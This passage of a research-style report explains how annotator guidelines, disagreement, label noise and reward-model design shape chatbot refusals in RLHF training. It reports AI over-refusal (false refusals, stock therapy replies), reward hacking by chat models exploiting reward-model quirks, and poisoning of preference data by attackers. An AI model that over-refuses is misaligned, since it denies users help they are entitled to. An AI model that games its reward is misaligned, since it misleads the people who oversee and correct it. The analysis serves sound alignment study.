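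OpenAI had already reported the wider problem in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), where it blamed some undesirable behaviour on underspecified instructions to labellers. The model sometimes gave advice on committing crimes, and it sometimes refused innocuous requests or hedged too much. Vague instructions therefore don't always make a chatbot more cautious, because the result depends on what annotators do when they are unsure.

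Even an instruction that seems clear may need several revisions. In the 2024 experiment, OpenAI asked its annotators to collect diverse answers to each prompt, but had to define "diverse" and give concrete examples while the work was under way. OpenAI also didn't specify at first how many harmless prompts needed an example of a bad refusal, and this omission had serious effects on the first model.

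Instructions about dangerous content can easily leave out the tone of refusals. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that the tone of safe answers affected users' experience, so Meta wrote a guideline for refusal tone and required all new safety data to follow it. It also revised older safety data, using a model to rewrite answers and people to edit them, and built a classifier to check the tone. Meta reported that the model's wording improved significantly.

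### Guidelines that reached the press

In 2025, journalists obtained two longer rulebooks. Inc.'s *Surge AI Left an Internal AI Safety Doc Public* (2025) describes an 83-page document from Surge AI, which hires contractors to train other companies' chatbots. Surge's clients include Google and OpenAI, and Futurism names Anthropic's Claude as one of the models its contractors work on. The document gives examples of similar requests that call for different responses:

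| The chatbot should refuse | The chatbot may answer |
|---|---|
| "How do I break into an office building?" | "How do people break into office buildings?" |
| A request for instructions for making a 3D-printed gun | A question about how guns are manufactured or how they compare |
| A request for an essay claiming that all gay people push an agenda | A request for a good joke about gay people, if the joke isn't insulting |

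The first pair differs mainly in grammar. Under these rules, the chatbot would refuse someone locked out of their own office but could answer a burglar who rephrased the question. The burglar would gain little, because the chatbot may give only a general explanation, such as that intruders avoid security and look for unsecured entrances. This limit on detail probably prevents more harm than the wording test does, but labels based on that test could still train a reward model to treat "how do I" as a warning sign.

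Thomas le Bonniec, who researches AI and digital labour at the Polytechnic Institute of Paris, told Inc. that the rules for what chatbots may say are often murky. He argued annotators have to work out whether a prompt comes from curiosity or dangerous intentions. Paired examples like Surge's make that easier by giving annotators something to look for in the text, although the text may be a poor guide to the user's intentions.

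Surge left annotators almost no discretion on medical advice. The chatbot must never give it and should instead use a "punt disclaimer", a stock reply that sends the user to a healthcare professional. This rule is easy to apply consistently, but it can produce refusals that follow the policy and that many users would still call false. The user who took a double dose of blood-pressure medicine would get the stock reply, whereas Meta's outline for Llama 2 called for an explanation of the risks.

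Surge was also trying to make its annotators less strict. The document is titled "Updated Safety Guidance", and according to its introduction, most of the changes allow chatbots to do more than before. Surge tells annotators that if they find themselves marking something unsafe that they personally think is fine, they "may well be misreading the rules or overthinking it". Surge therefore treats personal judgement as a useful check, while Mu and colleagues worried about annotators relying on it. However, Surge tells annotators to reconsider only when they are stricter than they would personally be, not when they are more lenient.

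It is unclear which chatbots these rules affected, if any. Inc. describes them as guidance for contract workers who train chatbots. Surge said the document was several years old and purely for internal research, although it was last updated in July 2024, a year before the story appeared.

The second rulebook is Meta's "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages that defines acceptable chatbot behaviour for the staff and contractors who build and train Meta's products. Global News carried a Reuters report on the document, which Meta confirmed was authentic. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved it.

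TechRadar's *Meta’s AI chatbot guidelines leak raises questions about child safety* reports that, under Meta's standards, the chatbot should reject most inappropriate requests for images but may sometimes deflect them with a joke. If a user asks for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift covering herself with her hands, the chatbot could show her holding an enormous fish. This response fits neither OpenAI's refusals nor its full answers, because it doesn't tell the user "no" or provide what they asked for. An annotator with only two labels, "refused" and "complied", would have trouble recording it.

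Meta's standards on health were far more permissive than Surge's rules. TechRadar reports that Meta's standards allowed even wrong or harmful health information as long as the chatbot added some kind of disclaimer. Surge also asked for a disclaimer, but in place of an answer.

### When the policy changes

Meta's standards had also permitted chatbots to flirt and engage in romantic role play with children. The company removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. If contractors had marked such an answer acceptable, their label became wrong under the new policy, even though they had followed their instructions. Surge's looser rules would instead make some earlier "unsafe" labels too strict.

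Old labels affect training for as long as they remain in the dataset. Suppose four-fifths of the comparisons for some kind of request date from before a policy change, and the remaining fifth reverse them. Training doesn't distinguish this conflict from any other disagreement between labels, so the reward model still scores the old preferred answer higher. The developer has to remove the old comparisons, correct them, or outweigh them with new ones.

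Mu and colleagues trained one model with outdated safety data and graded its refusals by OpenAI's current policy. On prompts that called for a hard refusal, it refused in the ideal style 0.0% of the time, the same as a model with no safety labels. A model trained with current human labels did so 93.8% of the time. The score counts only perfect hard refusals, so the model with outdated data may often have refused in the wrong style. The old and new datasets may also have differed in ways other than the policy. When the team kept the old labels but added an automatic reward based on the current rules, the score rose to 75.2%.

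How much relabelling is needed depends on what changed. If OpenAI replaced hard refusals with soft ones throughout its training set, annotators would have to rate four answers to each of 2,679 prompts, for a total of 10,716 ratings. They would also need 2,679 new ideal answers, because the old ones would be examples of the wrong style. If the existing answers didn't include any good soft refusals, annotators would also have to generate some to rate.

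A developer that decides to answer requests it used to refuse needs people to judge the answers again. Under the old policy, every answer with forbidden content scored 1, whether it was accurate or useless, so reversing the scale would not show which of these answers is best. Meta's approach of rewriting old answers works when the tone changes but the decision to decline stays the same, so it would not help here.

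Relabelling also takes time, and developers often discover they need it only after reinforcement learning has finished and the chatbot behaves badly. The team must then find the gap in the instructions, explain the new rule to annotators, and discard or redo the affected labels before retraining the reward model and the chat model. OpenAI audited its annotators' work weekly, partly to catch such gaps earlier.

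## Annotator disagreement, errors and quality control

Annotators often disagree even when they work from the same instructions. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic labelled about 320 comparisons that crowdworkers had already labelled. They chose the same answer as the crowdworkers only about 63% of the time, a result they called poor. Random choices would agree 50% of the time.

The 63% figure covers both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and it may be too low. The reward model was several percentage points less accurate on this sample than on the full test set, and the researchers suspected that the sample was unrepresentative. The largest reward model matched the researchers' choices slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though it was trained on the crowdworkers' labels, probably because training on many labels cancelled out some individual errors.

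### How to read an agreement figure

A percentage can be misleading when one label is much more common than the other. Suppose two annotators each call 90% of answers safe. If they handed out those labels at random, they would still agree on 82% of answers (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). A statistic called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

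A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. If the two annotators agree on 91% of answers and chance agreement is 82%, their kappa is 0.09 ÷ 0.18, or 0.5. Fleiss' kappa and Krippendorff's alpha apply the same idea to larger groups. Gwet's AC estimates chance agreement differently and gives much higher values when one label dominates. For these two annotators, its estimate of chance agreement is 18%, which gives a score of 0.89.

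Meta used Gwet's statistic to measure agreement between the people who evaluated Llama 2. Scores for helpfulness comparisons ran from 0.37 to 0.55 and were lowest when the two chatbots were closely matched. When raters looked for safety violations in answers to adversarial prompts, the scores ran from 0.70 to 0.95, with an average of 0.92 on Llama 2's own answers. But those answers contained few violations, so raters who nearly always marked "no violation" would have agreed most of the time. Agreement was lower on chatbots that broke the rules more often. Both sets of scores come from tests of finished chatbots, and agreement on Meta's training labels may have been higher or lower.

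Agreement on safety depends heavily on what people have to decide. For *SORRY-Bench* (2024), a test of whether chatbots refuse unsafe requests, six annotators marked the same 100 answers as refusals or compliance. For *SimpleSafetyTests* (2023), three trained annotators marked 3,000 answers as unsafe or not, using guidelines that the researchers had revised over several rounds. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues picked prompts that were hard for a classifier to label and asked people whether those prompts were harmful. Crowdworkers for BeaverTails labelled single answers and also compared answers.

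| Question | Source | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Did the chatbot refuse or comply? | *SORRY-Bench* | Kappa 0.905 |
| Is this answer unsafe? | *SimpleSafetyTests* | Kappa 0.83 |
| Is this answer safe in all 14 categories? | Ji and colleagues | 81.68% |
| Is this difficult prompt harmful? | Ferrao and colleagues | Kappa 0.55 |
| Which answer is more helpful? | Ji and colleagues | 62.39% |
| Which answer is less harmful? | Ji and colleagues | 60.91% |

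People can easily tell when a chatbot has refused, but find it harder to judge whether an answer is unsafe. In BeaverTails, annotators agreed least about which of two answers was less harmful. They agreed on the safety label 81.68% of the time. About 55% of the question-answer pairs were unsafe, so chance agreement was about 51% and kappa was roughly 0.63. The harmlessness comparisons are used to train a reward model, and their kappa is about 0.22 if chance agreement is 50%.

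Two annotators can also agree on most answers but produce quite different datasets. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation* (2026), two people labelled the same 1,050 prompts and answers. One marked 161 as harmful and the other marked 103. They may have disagreed on as few as 58, or 5.5% of the total, but a developer using the second person's labels would have had about a third fewer examples of harm.

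The same raters can agree much more about one chatbot's answers than another's. *Red Teaming Multimodal Language Models* (2025) had 17 people rate how harmful answers were on a five-point scale. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between raters, was 0.818 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 0.534 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5. The lower figure does not necessarily mean the raters were more careless with Claude, because a few disagreements are enough to pull alpha down when nearly all of a chatbot's answers are rated at one end of the scale.

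### Mistakes, vague instructions and values

Annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake, because the instructions were vague, or because they have different values. A developer can catch mistakes by having a second person check the work, and can rewrite vague instructions. If annotators sincerely disagree about what is harmful, the developer has to decide whose judgement to use.

Anthropic's crowdworkers made some plain mistakes, such as often preferring answers with broken web links even though Anthropic had told them to reward honest answers. Some annotators favoured a US suicide hotline for users anywhere in the world, but they were filling a gap in OpenAI's instructions.

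*From Representational Harms to Quality-of-Service Harms* (2024), a study of Llama 2's safety training, describes a disagreement that looks more like a difference in background. Llama 2 wrote that someone called Tanaka had never been to Lebanon because he was too busy working as a ninja. An annotator with an East Asian background marked this as harmful, but a North African annotator did not.

The same study gives some evidence on the effect of vague instructions. Annotators disagreed on about 8% of one Llama 2 model's answers before the researchers wrote guidelines, and on about 3% afterwards. However, the annotators had also had more practice by then and were labelling different answers, so the guidelines may not explain the whole drop. In 45 cases, annotators disagreed over whether an answer was an ordinary refusal or a harmful one, partly because a refusal that warns about stereotypes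 can resemble one that repeats them.

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested whether disagreement comes from the items or from the way people judge them. They had 33 students on a graduate computer science course judge 720 items from Anthropic's dataset, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness, with two students judging each item. In one format, the students rated each answer from 1 to 5. In the other, they chose the better of two answers, or neither, and recorded how much better it was.

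When the students compared answers directly, they agreed on the preference 59% of the time. Agreement was 54% when the researchers inferred preferences from the ratings. Mostly different items caused disagreement in the two formats, with a correlation of only 0.2. If certain items were simply ambiguous, the same ones should have caused disagreement in both.

Even a single student's ratings and comparisons of the same answers implied the same preference only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed. The difference is larger when measured by kappa, which was 0.50 for students against themselves and about 0.40 between students. People's values probably don't change much from one labelling session to the next, so much of this disagreement must come from close calls, inattention or the format.

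Dsouza and Kovatchev's experiment is the best evidence against putting most disagreement down to values, but they deliberately kept the instructions vague. They asked students to rate "quality" without defining it, so a student could have been thinking about helpfulness in one session and safety in the next. The experiment therefore cannot show how much disagreement would remain under a detailed safety policy.

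### Who is judging

In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) set out to measure how raters differ in their judgements. They recruited 123 raters in the United States from several age and ethnic groups. Every rater judged the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into unsafe answers. The raters answered 16 questions about harm, bias, misinformation, politics and policy violations, and the researchers counted a rater's verdict as "unsafe" if any answer was "yes". After removing 19 raters for poor work, they had 104 verdicts on each conversation, compared with the usual three to five.

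With so many verdicts, researchers can see how much a small panel's decision depends on chance. Suppose 40% of all raters would call a conversation unsafe. A randomly chosen panel of three would have a majority for "unsafe" about 35% of the time, so the label recorded in the dataset would depend on who was on the panel.

Safety experts also labelled the 350 conversations, and their label differed from the crowd's majority on 34% of them. In 30% of the conversations the expert said "unsafe" and the crowd said "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. The experts were in-house staff who write guidelines for raters, and the questions included whether the chatbot promoted a brand, so some of the gap probably reflects the experts' better knowledge of company policy. A developer training on the crowd's votes would have had far fewer examples of unsafe answers than one training on the experts' labels.

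Agreement also varied between ethnic groups. Latine raters agreed with one another the most by one measure, and white raters did by two others. Aroyo and colleagues say more work is needed to separate sincere differences in belief from careless rating, poor task design and bad items.

*DisaBench* (2026), a test for harms to disabled people, found clearer signs that personal experience affects ratings. Its four raters ranked the categories of harm in almost the same order but differed considerably in how severely they judged prompts, with median ratings from 2 to 4. Each rater's highest ratings tended to match their own experience of disability. When they judged whether chatbots' answers were harmful, average kappa was just 0.31. Agreement was highest on physical harm and stereotyping, while kappa was 0.09 for answers that expressed pity. Annotators who have often been condescended to probably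 judge such answers differently from those who haven't.

BeaverTails found more disagreement when annotators were asked which of two answers was worse than when they were asked whether one answer was unsafe, perhaps because many of its pairs were closely matched. The opposite would be expected if annotators agreed about the order of harms but not about where to draw the line. On the present evidence, differences in values probably explain more of the disagreement about identity and offence than about topics such as instructions for a robbery. No study here measures how much of the disagreement is due to each cause.

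### How many labels are wrong

The 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers is consistent with very different error rates. If the researchers were always right, the crowdworkers were wrong 37% of the time. If both groups made mistakes equally often and independently, each was wrong about 25% of the time (0.75² + 0.25² = 0.625). And if they disagreed only because they had different ideas of what was harmful or helpful, there might be few mistakes.

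Later estimates for Anthropic's dataset fall in the same range. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates that 38.97% of its labels are noisy. *RLTHF* (2025) used a model to find the 25% of labels that looked wrong and reversed them. A chat model trained on the altered labels beat its starting model 55.7% of the time, a bigger improvement than training on the original labels produced.

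The *RLTHF* result suggests that the reversals corrected more labels than they spoiled. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports something similar for the 20% of its comparisons with the weakest measured preference. But a model used to flag surprising labels will also flag those from annotators with unusual but sincere views. Reversing their choices would make the dataset more consistent, but it would record the opposite of what they thought.

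### What random mistakes do to the score

Suppose a user asks for a phishing email, and 95% of careful annotators would prefer a refusal to an answer containing one. If the annotators make no mistakes, the reward model fits their labels best when it scores the refusal log(0.95 ÷ 0.05), or about 2.9, above the unsafe answer.

Suppose that 20% of the labels get reversed at random, for example because annotators click the wrong button. The refusal is then recorded as better in 77% of all cases. In 76% (0.95 × 0.8), the annotator meant to choose it, and in 1% (0.05 × 0.2), the annotator meant to choose the email. The best gap falls to log(0.77 ÷ 0.23), or about 1.2.

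The same error rate has less effect on cases where careful annotators are already divided:

| Careful annotators who prefer the refusal | Observed with 20% reversed | Gap without errors | Gap with errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 2.94 | 1.21 |
| 80% | 68% | 1.39 | 0.75 |
| 60% | 56% | 0.41 | 0.24 |

Even if every careful annotator preferred the refusal, the observed rate would be only 80% and the gap only 1.39. More labels of the same quality wouldn't help, because they would only make the estimate of 77% or 80% more precise.

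The refusal still scores higher in every row, so random mistakes may do little damage if nothing else affects the reward. But suppose the developer adds a separate helpfulness score, on which the phishing email scores 2 points higher than the refusal. The refusal then wins by about 0.9 points with clean safety labels but loses by about 0.8 with the errors. On a harmless request, the same kind of error would reduce the advantage of a useful answer over a false refusal.

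Errors are worse when they cluster on certain prompts. An overall error rate of 20% could mean that annotators are never wrong about two-thirds of prompts and wrong 60% of the time about the rest, perhaps because those prompts involve chemistry they don't understand. On the chemistry prompts, a refusal that 95% of careful annotators would prefer wins only 41% of the recorded comparisons, so the reward model learns to score the unsafe answer higher. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* notes that errors in preference data tend to depend on the prompt, and that complex or ambiguous prompts draw more disagreement.

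### Experiments with reversed labels

In *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024) reversed labels at random in four public datasets and trained reward models on the altered data. Two of the datasets contain safety comparisons. The table shows how much of its best accuracy each reward model kept with 30% of the labels reversed.

| Starting model | Anthropic's dataset | Peking University's SafeRLHF |
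|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 88.6% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama-1B | 90.1% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2 7B | 78.9% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 92.7% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues concluded that the datasets tolerate noise extremely well. That seems too generous for some of these results, because random guessing gets half the comparisons right. A reward model that started at 70% accuracy and kept 78.9% of that accuracy would be right only about 55% of the time.

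Their explanation for the robustness matches the calculation above. Accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher score, and random reversals mostly shrink the gap between the scores without changing their order. As the researchers reversed more labels, the reward models' predicted preferences moved towards 50%. The shift was faster with Anthropic's dataset than with some others, which the researchers took as a sign that its labels may already have been noisier.

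*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) tested a newer reward model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, on a standard benchmark. The model scored 0.804 when 25% of the training labels had random noise, which the paper describes as competitive with the noise-free result. It scored 0.532, close to guessing, when all the labels were random. In every condition except the fully random one, scores on the benchmark's safety questions stayed between 0.743 and 0.895. Safety preferences may be easier to learn from noisy labels because the right choice is often obvious, but a benchmark that included only obvious choices would give the same result. The noise was also milder than in the previous experiment, because a random label is often correct by chance.

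Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chat model directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, seems riskier. In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026), researchers reversed up to 40% of the labels used for safety training, and models trained with standard DPO got markedly worse. A variant that also used an external reward model, not trained on the reversed labels, held up best. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) found a similar rapid decline with DPO in more general training. In both papers, the researchers were promoting more robust methods and so had a reason to choose tests on which DPO does badly, but their results agree.

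These noise experiments measured accuracy or how often one model's answers beat another's. They don't give separate rates for false refusals and unsafe answers, so the effect of random labelling mistakes on what a chatbot refuses is still largely inferred from the arithmetic.

*SAFER* (2025) cites studies in which attackers manipulated models by altering less than 1% of the preference data.

### How developers check the work

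Meta put most of its effort into choosing annotators. For Llama 2, candidates had to pass four tests:

1. A 50-minute test of grammar, reading comprehension and writing style. Candidates needed 90% on the first part to continue, then an average score of 4 on the other two.
2. Forty-two questions on sensitive topics, ranking answers and writing. Candidates had to agree with Meta's criteria on 80% of the answers and score 4 out of 5 for their writing.
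3. Thirty-one questions on grading and ranking answers. Candidates had to match the Meta team's preferences on more than 26.
4. A writing test in which candidates answered at least 6 of 18 prompts and needed an average score above 4.

The second and third tests should make labels more consistent, since they select people who already judge answers as Meta does. But a candidate who understood the questions and had a different view of sensitive topics could fail, so high agreement among the annotators would partly reflect who had been turned away. Selecting annotators this way is reasonable if the aim is to apply Meta's policy, but it is a poor way to find out what the public considers harmful.

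Experienced content managers then reviewed the annotations by hand. They approved good ones, corrected small problems, and rejected the rest with feedback. Their criteria, which included grammar, following the prompt and avoiding forbidden content, are better suited to judging written answers than a choice between two refusals. Meta still had trouble with Llama 3, its next generation of models, and reported that the human data it bought from vendors was prone to errors and inconsistencies, particularly where the safety policy was nuanced.

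Anthropic hardly checked its labels. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well and had interesting conversations with the model would also judge its answers well, so they spot-checked the writing, which was easier. They measured agreement on the labels only afterwards, and it was 63%. This gives little reason to rely on checking writing instead of labels, though it doesn't prove the guess wrong, since they didn't compare good writers with bad ones.

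The researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, than on Mechanical Turk, where workers earned a fixed amount per task. This was their impression from running the project, and they did not test whether hourly pay improved the labels. The Mechanical Turk workers were much faster and produced about 80% of the data.

Aroyo and colleagues treated it as a warning sign if a rater often took less than half, a third or a quarter of the median time on a conversation. They also removed raters who gave every conversation the same label. These checks catch raters who aren't reading but miss those who read carefully and misunderstand the policy. OpenAI's weekly audits, in which staff reviewed a sample of labels, could catch that kind of error.

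None of these developers reported how refusals changed when they added or removed a check. The guidelines for labelling Llama 2's answers coincided with a measured fall in disagreement, but the researchers were evaluating the model, not training it. Mu and colleagues showed that adding low-rated refusals, which OpenAI's comparison data had lacked, stopped a chat model from refusing everything, but this repair did not correct mistaken labels.

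### Contractors who use AI or choose at random

Annotators have become harder to check now that a chatbot can do their job for them. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reported in September that companies supplying contractors to OpenAI had dismissed several for using AI to do their work. One contractor told him that this happened "all the time". Another, who had been dismissed, said they used AI because they "needed a little boost". Two of his sources worked for Mercor, which hires people to train AI. Mercor said its contracts forbid using language models to complete projects and that it immediately removes anyone it catches.

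According to an internal document that Cox obtained, reviewers must judge whether a contractor has used AI, but they can't use detection software, which the document calls unreliable. Instead, they look for repeated words, typical AI punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They must not tell contractors what made them suspicious, so that others can't learn to hide the signs. This secrecy makes sense for catching cheats, but it makes it difficult for contractors who simply write like a chatbot to defend themselves.

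These clues are most useful when the contractor has to write something, because a choice between two answers contains no punctuation to inspect. Agreement statistics may not help either. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models tended to agree with one another more than the study's human annotators did, so if several contractors paste the same comparison into a chatbot, their labels could look unusually reliable.

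Cox also spoke to a contractor who had trained models for various AI companies and felt guilty about the work. This person said they either paid no attention and chose at random, or deliberately chose the worst answer. They doubted it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating answers too.

They are probably right about a large project in which the work is evenly shared. If one label in a hundred came from someone who always chose the worse answer, the gap of 2.9 in the phishing example would fall only to about 2.8. In Anthropic's early data, roughly 20 people produced about 80% of the work, so each of them supplied about 4% of the labels on average. If one of them had always chosen the worse answer, the gap would have fallen to about 2.4.

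## How ratings become behaviour through the reward model

Reinforcement learning trains the chatbot to give responses that the reward model scores highly. The chatbot therefore learns to refuse wherever refusing scores well, even if annotators would have wanted an answer.

### Why "I can't answer that" scores well

A comparison records which answer an annotator preferred, but not why. Suppose annotators see many requests for bomb recipes and always prefer a short refusal to a recipe. A reward model could fit those choices by giving dangerous instructions low scores. It could also fit them by giving high scores to apologies, or to any refusal of a prompt that mentions a bomb. All these rules fit the training data, but they give different results when somebody asks how to make bath bombs. To distinguish between these rules, the reward model needs comparisons in which annotators preferred a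 helpful answer over a refusal when the request was harmless, and red-teaming produces few of those.

A stock refusal is also easy for the chat model to learn, because the same sentence works for every harmful request, while helpful answers have to vary. As Bai and colleagues point out, the chat model only has to learn to recognise harmful requests. It may not even need to do that accurately. Suppose refusing scores 3 points more than complying when a request is harmful, and 1 point less when it is harmless. Refusing then scores higher on average whenever the chance of harm is above 25%, so a chat model that can't tell harmful requests from harmless ones would refuse many that are probably fine.

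Something like this seems to have happened to the early Anthropic models that recommended therapy to any displeased user. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had over-optimised harmlessness and under-optimised helpfulness. They expected such a model to be very difficult to red-team but not very helpful.

Collecting more harmlessness comparisons might not have solved this. If raters judge a flat refusal to be the least harmful answer, their comparisons don't train the reward model to score a more thoughtful reply above it.

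High scores are also less trustworthy than low ones. To test this, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a chat model against one reward model and scored its answers with both. The scores were similar at first, but after about 150,000 training samples the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, because the chat model had begun to exploit its quirks. Larger reward models were less prone to this problem.

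This check can miss the problem with refusals. The same workers, following the same instructions, produced both halves of the data, so both reward models could give bland refusals high scores. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the two models might fail in the same way.

They also found that a reward model trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons or mainly on harmlessness comparisons did much worse than chance on the other kind, meaning it tended to give the higher score to the answer annotators had rejected. A reward model trained on both kinds could learn to give higher scores to helpful answers to ordinary requests and to polite refusals of harmful ones.

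### Llama 2's two reward models

Meta trained two reward models for Llama 2, one for safety and one for helpfulness. Touvron and colleagues thought a single model might be less accurate, because it would have to both judge which answer was better and distinguish adversarial prompts from safe ones. The safety model's training data included Meta's own comparisons and Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons, for which Anthropic had asked workers to pick the more harmful answer. Llama 2's refusals therefore depend partly on those workers' choices.

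Each answer still needs a single reward, so Meta used a rule to choose between the two scores, which both run from 0 to 1:

- If the prompt is tagged as risky, or the answer's safety score is below 0.15, the reward is the safety score.
- Otherwise, the reward is the helpfulness score.

In an example from the paper, a user asks how a Ponzi scheme operates and how its masterminds set it up. The answer explains how the organisers attract investors and fake documents, then warns that such schemes are illegal. It scores 0.21 for safety and 0.98 for helpfulness. Since 0.21 is above the threshold, the answer's reward is 0.98 if the prompt is untagged, but only 0.21 if it is tagged. Touvron and colleagues treat this answer as unsafe, although much of it could have come from an encyclopedia.

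The rule gives these rewards to four answers from the paper:

| Answer | Safety score | Helpfulness score | Reward if untagged | Reward if tagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explains Ponzi schemes | 0.21 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.21 |
| Refuses to help cheat car buyers | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Accepts an invitation to get pizza | 0.58 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.58 |
| Declines the same invitation | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.70 |

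The last two answers respond to the same prompt, in which the user asks the chatbot to play a woman who thinks pineapple on pizza is "an abomination" and then invites her out for a slice. One version of Llama 2 plays along, while another declines and objects to the word "abomination". The second answer is a false refusal, but the safety model gives it the higher score. If someone had tagged this prompt as risky, training would have favoured the refusal.

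On a tagged prompt, the helpfulness score doesn't affect the reward, so a useful answer can beat a refusal only if the safety model scores it higher. On an untagged prompt, the safety score stops affecting the reward once it reaches 0.15. An answer with a helpfulness score of 0.98 gets a reward of 0.98 if its safety score is 0.16, but only 0.14 if its safety score is 0.14.

Meta chose the threshold using its safety test set. Of the answers that scored below 0.15, 89% were unsafe (the precision), but only 55% of all unsafe answers scored that low (the recall). So for every 100 unsafe answers, the threshold would catch 55, along with about 7 safe ones. The other 45 would be scored on helpfulness unless the prompt was tagged. A higher threshold would probably have caught more of them, but also penalised more safe answers to ordinary questions.

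Before using the rewards, Meta converted each score s to log(s/(1 − s)) and then rescaled the results to a standard spread. The first step stretches the ends of the range, so 0.98 becomes about 3.9 and 0.21 becomes about −1.3. Touvron and colleagues found that the rescaling made training more stable.

Meta tested the effect of safety training by comparing a version of Llama 2 trained with adversarial prompts in the reinforcement learning stage with one trained without them. The first version gave far fewer answers with very low safety scores, and its helpfulness scores held steady. This is encouraging, but Meta's own reward models assigned the scores. If the safety reward model scored refusals too highly, extra refusals would have appeared as an improvement.

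A later design penalises false refusals directly. In *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026), the reward on harmless prompts is the average of a helpfulness score and a score from another language model that checks for refusals. That model grades answers from 1, for a direct answer, to 5, for one that refuses even safe related requests or scolds the user. Like Meta's rule, this depends on someone sorting the prompts correctly.

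### Close calls

The reward model is much better at predicting strong preferences than weak ones. Meta tested both of its reward models on safety comparisons held out of training. The table shows how often each model gave the higher score to the answer the annotator preferred.

| Annotator's rating of the preferred answer | Safety model | Helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 94.3% | 89.9% |
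| Better | 76.3% | 73.2% |
| Slightly better | 65.7% | 63.8% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 55.3% | 54.5% |

Overall, the safety model matched the annotators 64.5% of the time. The helpfulness model did nearly as well, at 62.8%, perhaps because its training data also included some safety comparisons.

Accuracy is low on close calls partly because people also agree less about similar answers. Touvron and colleagues argue that accuracy on clearly different answers matters most for improving the chatbot. That is reasonable if the aim is to stop it from giving instructions for making bombs, but it is less reassuring about false refusals. An annotator who has to choose the safest answer might well rate the Linux command and a refusal as nearly equal, even though the refusal is useless to the user.

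Close calls can still change the chatbot's behaviour. If the reward model's mistakes on them are random, they should largely cancel out over thousands of prompts. But if the reward model slightly favours answers that include a warning, reinforcement learning will train the chatbot to favour warnings everywhere.

### How far training can move the chat model

The training of Llama 2 and Anthropic's models also uses InstructGPT's penalty for moving away from the starting model. On average, the penalty equals β times the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence is the average of log(P_chat/P_start) over the chat model's answers, where P_chat and P_start are the probabilities that the chat model and the starting model assign to an answer. If training has changed nothing, the divergence is zero.

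Suppose the starting model refuses a certain kind of request 10% of the time, and training raises this to 90%. If nothing else about the answers changes, the divergence is:

0.9 × log(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 × log(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76

Meta set β to 0.01 for its smaller Llama 2 models and 0.005 for the larger ones, so this change would lower the chat model's reward by less than 0.02 points. Even if the chat model always gave one particular refusal that the starting model would write once in a million answers, the divergence would be about 13.8 and the penalty at most 0.14. A refusal that scores much better than the alternatives would easily gain more reward than that penalty takes away.

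Touvron and colleagues found that the penalty stabilised training and reduced reward hacking, in which a chat model gets high scores from the reward model but low ones from people. The penalty is probably better at preventing gibberish than false refusals, because the starting model would almost never write gibberish but may already refuse some requests in fluent English.

Anthropic's penalty was weaker still, with a coefficient of 0.001. Since the divergence was typically below 100, the penalty usually came to less than 0.1 points. Bai and colleagues thought it probably had little effect and might be unnecessary. They also found that for much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence, so doubling the gain in reward required about four times as much divergence from the starting model.

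For most of Llama 2's development, Meta relied on rejection sampling, using the answers that the reward model picked for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). This can also make refusals much more common. Suppose the model refuses 5% of the time and a refusal always scores highest. If it writes ten answers to each prompt, about 40% of the new training examples will be refusals, because that is the chance that at least one of the ten is a refusal. Only the largest Llama 2 model generated these answers. Meta trained the smaller models on its selected answers, so any habits it had picked up could spread to them.

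### Setting a limit on harm

Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues developed at Peking University, also scores helpfulness and harm separately, with a reward model R for helpfulness and a cost model C for harm. The cost model learns from the annotators' safety labels as well as their rankings, so unsafe answers tend to score above zero and safe ones below it.

Ideally, every answer would have a cost of zero or less. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that, so Dai and colleagues put the limit on the average instead:

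maximise average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

The number d controls how strict the limit is. To apply the limit, training maximises R − λC, where the weight λ changes during training. λ rises when the average cost is over the limit, making harm count for more, and falls when the average is under it, making helpfulness count for more.

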